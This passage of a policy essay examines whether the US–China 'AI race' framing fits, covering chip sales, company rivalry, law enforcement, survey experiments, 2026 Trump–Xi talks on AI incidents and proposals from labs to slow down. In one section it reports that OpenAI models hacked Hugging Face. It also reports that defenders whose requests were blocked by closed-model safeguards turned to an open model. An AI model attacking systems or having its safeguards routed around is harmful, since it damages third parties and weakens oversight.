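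The two countries also want different things. In the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan says American developers are focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a human can. He thinks Chinese officials care more about putting AI to use across the economy, which is also the focus of the AI+ Initiative. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, expects no clear moment when somebody reaches AGI, and says one could argue that a form of it already exists. He also thinks the race is a real motive in China, but more of a "rationalization of policy" after the fact in the United States.

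The case for selling American chips to China depends on the goal of the race. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, NVIDIA's second most powerful AI chip. The sale helps a rival if the goal is to build the strongest AI model, but it may keep Chinese developers on American hardware if the contest is over whose technology the world uses. Kahl fears that it will instead help Chinese companies spread their own products. Chan says export controls slow Chinese laboratories now but also encourage China to make its own chips.

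Whether the sale helps America "win" depends on which contest is meant. A government that wants to delay Chinese frontier models should measure how many months they lag, and one that wants to keep customers should measure sales. Almost a year after the decision, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that evidence, the sale had neither given China much computing power nor done much to keep it dependent on American chips.

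Kahl's argument is weakest if the contests don't stay separate. An AI model that was much better at research could design better chips and robots, and a lead in models would then spread to the other fields. People who expect this have reason to treat frontier models as the contest that decides the rest.

### Companies and countries have different rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, and both are usually ahead of every Chinese developer. In the Brookings discussion, Chan describes the American laboratories as racing one another to AGI. He says this race is driving their spending on data centres and computing, which estimates put at a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

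Competition between companies in the same country affects safety testing. Suppose three American developers are within weeks of one another and the best Chinese developer is seven months behind. Each American company has a reason to cut its tests short because it is competing with the other two. If the government makes all three test for an extra month, their order stays the same and the country still leads China by six months. A voluntary promise works less well, because a company that breaks it gains on the others. Officials who treat the United States as a single competitor will count the extra month as a loss to China and overlook that it would keep American companies from cutting tests short to compete with one another.

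Companies' interests can also differ from their government's. Edelman says American companies have told him privately that they are uncomfortable running Chinese open-weight models but will do it anyway, because the models cost about 5 percent as much as American ones. A policy of "beating China" would have to deny these companies that saving or offer them a cheap American alternative.

### Countries outside the contest

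Most countries won't build a frontier model and don't want to follow one power in everything. Japan launched the G7's Hiroshima Process in 2023, which produced an international code of conduct for AI developers, yet its own 2025 AI law has no fines. Vietnam's law, which took effect in March 2026, sorts AI systems by risk much as the EU's does, but it also creates a fund for developing AI. Neither country fits a ranking from first to last, and J.P. Singh's study of national strategies found other mixed approaches.

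For such countries, the main practical problem is often that foreign rules don't fit together. Singapore has a testing framework called AI Verify. In 2023 it worked with the American standards agency NIST on a document that matches the framework's items with those in NIST's guidance on AI risks. A company that has done one set of checks can use the document to see how much of the other it has already covered. This work doesn't put either country ahead, but it spares small companies from paying for the same test twice.

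Access is another concern. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard European officials worry that Washington could cut off the American AI their companies depend on. They didn't want to rely on Chinese infrastructure either. A government in that position should make sure its hospitals and ministries can change suppliers quickly, whoever has the best AI model this year.

China has used these worries to recruit partners. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China pitched it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial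 of technology". Roytburg takes this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of any rules that would favour a few top AI models over open ones.

The number of members is a poor measure of Chinese influence, because a government can join for cheap technology and training while still buying American services and copying its privacy law from Europe. The US government would learn more by asking what these countries want from China and whether American companies could offer it too.

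### Passing a law and enforcing it

Ranking countries by the date of their first general AI law leaves out regulation under older laws. The United States would rank near the bottom, yet in December 2023 its Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The commission used its general consumer protection powers, which are decades older than the technology. It acted more than a year before the first bans in the EU's AI Act began to apply in February 2025.

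Europe had also acted before it had an AI law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month. OpenAI restored it after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and a check on users' ages. Many member states later missed the AI Act's August 2025 deadline for naming national enforcement authorities.

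These cases show that officials need staff, technical skill and the power to obtain records. A government that hurries to be first may pass the law and leave these for later. The cases don't prove that old laws are enough, since neither authority could have used those laws to demand a safety framework from a frontier developer.

### Dangers that a lead doesn't remove

In the summer of 2026, AI models from the American company OpenAI hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reports.

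Delangue has an interest in praising open models because his business depends on them, and attackers can use them too. But the incident suggests a policy that the race framing makes easy to miss. Developers could agree in advance to give trusted defenders, including those in other countries, access to capabilities that safeguards normally block.

Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead can help against a rival with weaker tools, but it doesn't protect against an accident with the leader's own model. Such an accident may be more likely if the leader got ahead by testing less.

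### Does the framing change people's minds?

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race in a survey of 2,000 American adults, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). All participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of about 500 read nothing more, while three other groups of about the same size each read a short news article as well. One article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another warned that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

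Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

Neither the message about staying ahead nor the Hawking message had a clear effect on either answer. The Musk message reduced agreement with military investment by a reported 27 percent but didn't clearly increase support for cooperation. On average, people agreed weakly with both statements, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so many Americans apparently saw no contradiction between competing and cooperating.

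The null results don't rule out small effects. If half of each group agrees with a statement, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 500 is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 3.2 percentage points, so a difference of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. This is only a rough guide, because Zhang and Dafoe used a scale of agreement instead of a yes-or-no answer. A bigger limitation is that even the control group read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show what people would have thought if nobody had mentioned one.

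*Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Michael Horowitz, 2016) came closer to testing the effect of a rival. In its survey experiments, Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. The race framing may therefore work better for weapons than for AI in general.

In a 2025 poll, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on technological competition, asked roughly 3,000 adults to choose between safety rules and speed. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed. The poll didn't randomly assign people to hear different messages, so it can't show how much years of hearing about the race had changed their views.

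Experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau (2017) gave 3,000 Americans a short article about reducing carbon emissions that described the effort as a war, a race or an issue. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and were more willing to save energy than readers of the race version. But David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz (2015) found that describing cancer as an enemy made people less willing to limit risky habits such as drinking, perhaps because people don't associate fighting with holding back. It also made them no more willing to take active steps against the disease. In Italy, Francesca Panzeri and colleagues (2021) found no general effect of describing Covid-19 as a war, although the metaphor seemed to influence some groups, such as people on the political right.

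Hauser and Schwarz's result is the most suggestive for AI, because safety rules also require people to hold back. But all of these experiments tested ordinary people who had just read one short text. Officials know more about the subject, hear about the race every week and listen to lobbyists. A single article probably wouldn't change their views much, though years of repetition might.

### What American and Chinese officials agreed in 2026

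Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In Beijing in May, officials discussed a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful AI models. Software flaws that Anthropic found with Mythos had alarmed banks and governments. Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that he didn't think there would be any talks if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

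Some Chinese commentators drew the opposite conclusion, claiming that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026). So people on each side took the same talks as proof that their own country was winning. Because the race framing fits both readings equally well, it is little help in preparing for such talks.

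The May summit settled little. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang calls it "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. The first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency took place in New York in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng as part of wider consultations on trade. Biden administration officials had held one in Geneva in May 2024, without an announced result. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the New York exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language.

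That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and before meeting Xi he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Yet his Treasury secretary had just proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. After the summit, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel and hold another dialogue in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

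Opposing a global regulator is consistent with wanting a hotline to Beijing, because a regulator could limit what American companies build and a warning would not. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963.

Governments may not use a channel even when they have one. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments haven't publicly explained who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert. The two governments also need common terms. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that, before the talks, the consultant Paul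 Triolo expected officials to start with basics such as the definition of a frontier model.

What governments report will depend on what they gain by reporting it. Suppose an AI agent from country A accidentally damages computers in country B, and a warning from A would lower the chance that B takes this for an attack from 10 percent to 2 percent. If retaliation would do A 100 units of harm, the warning prevents 8 units on average, so A should send it even if admitting the fault does 5 units of harm. Now suppose A discovers a dangerous ability in a model it hasn't released. B has noticed nothing, so there is no misunderstanding to prevent, and a warning would still do A 5 units of harm. A will probably keep quiet. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the channel will carry news of accidents the other side would notice anyway. It will work less well for the early warnings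 that China needs if it waits for American companies to discover new dangers first.

In a November article for the Chinese magazine *Caixin*, Abiri calls the channel a good first step but notes that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

American officials gave mixed signals about AI talks with China. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

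Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't describe a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Bessent was more definite, announcing that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow an AI system to choose targets once a person had approved the operation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)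 mentions human control of AI in general but not the military. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

If both governments confirmed it, it would still go further than the last such statement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

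Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, but the leaders still met. This is good evidence that rivalry over chips doesn't prevent talks about accidents, though the talks have yet to produce a commitment that requires either side to give anything up.

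Officials held the first dialogue alongside trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt work on safety. Linking the two draws senior people's attention and gives each government something to bargain with. But an incident channel has to work even when relations are at their worst, so it needs its own staff and regular tests. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes.

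### Companies propose to slow down

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI went further than either government. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's promises, and later a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reports, and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg notes that this undercuts the industry's usual argument that it can't escape the race. She also points out that a few rich companies could most easily meet the testing requirements these leaders propose.

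On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure. A model with lower perplexity predicts text better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, the same −ln *q* that developers reduce in distillation. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50 percent has a perplexity of 2.

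Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could make its model far more powerful by training it to use tools, without improving its predictions or reaching the limit.

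The two companies can disagree about the measure and still share an interest in a limit, because each is the other's closest rival. A pact between them to slow down wouldn't bind Chinese laboratories or other American ones, and because they are competitors, it might break antitrust law unless the government approved it. But a lead of several months over China leaves room for a short pause. A longer pause would need Chinese developers to take part, which is a reason to discuss testing with Beijing before anyone needs one.

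### Where competition is real

The race framing fits military uses best. If one navy's AI can find the other's submarines, one side's gain is the other's loss, and being a year ahead could matter in a war. But neither side gains from a war that starts because a machine misread a radar signal.

Countries also really do compete for chips. A company in Texas and a company in Shanghai can run the same open-weight model at the same time, but they can't both use the same chip. While advanced chips are scarce, each one that goes to China is one that an American company doesn't get. Kahl considers computing power America's biggest advantage.

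Early influence over technical standards can last for decades. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained why in 1989. Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, and each buyer gains one unit of value for every earlier buyer of the same technology. Once the first technology leads by more than ten users, even people who prefer the second by ten units will choose the first, so its lead keeps growing.

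The advantage of being first in AI depends on how hard it is for customers to switch. Programmers can often replace one AI model with another by changing a few lines of code, so being first with a model locks in few customers. Leaving NVIDIA is harder because developers have spent years writing software for its chips.

Edelman's example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. He blames America's defeat on standardisation, manufacturing and a lack of investment at the right time, and says China is now repeating the strategy with cheap open models. But companies from rival countries also cooperated on 5G. They wrote a common standard so that phones would work everywhere, while competing over whose patents it would use. A government that stayed out to avoid helping its rivals would have lost influence over the standard.

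### Other ways to describe the situation

People who dislike the race framing have proposed several replacements, and each of them can also mislead.

| Description | What it explains well | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Weapons, chips, early standards | Shared dangers, enforcement, most other countries |
| Asymmetric bipolarity | Different American and Chinese strengths | Rivalry between companies, and other countries' choices |
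| Coordination problem | Incident warnings, common tests | Cheating, and disputes over who gives up what |
| Parallel experiments | Different rules for similar products | Pressure from powerful countries, and harm during the trial |

A coordination problem has two stable outcomes, and each side would choose caution if it trusted the other to do the same. The incident channel fits this description well because neither country gains from a misunderstanding. Seeing the problem this way encourages officials to look for ways to build trust, such as inspections or shared test results.

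But governments can fail to agree for reasons that more trust wouldn't fix. Both might want a common definition of a frontier model and still disagree about it, because a definition based on computing power would cover different companies from one based on hacking tests. Some officials may also prefer winning to any agreement, and would treat the other side's restraint as an opportunity.

Describing national approaches as parallel experiments encourages governments to collect evidence and learn from foreign mistakes. The description fits rules on labels and companion chatbots, which a country can change without much effect on its neighbours. But nobody designs these experiments or assigns countries to them at random, and a powerful country can push others into copying its rules before there are any results.

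The word "experiment" can also make waiting seem harmless. A government that spends two years watching whether a foreign ban on addictive chatbots works may write a better law, but children who use the chatbots in the meantime have no protection. A well-designed policy would include temporary rules to protect them while officials wait for the evidence.
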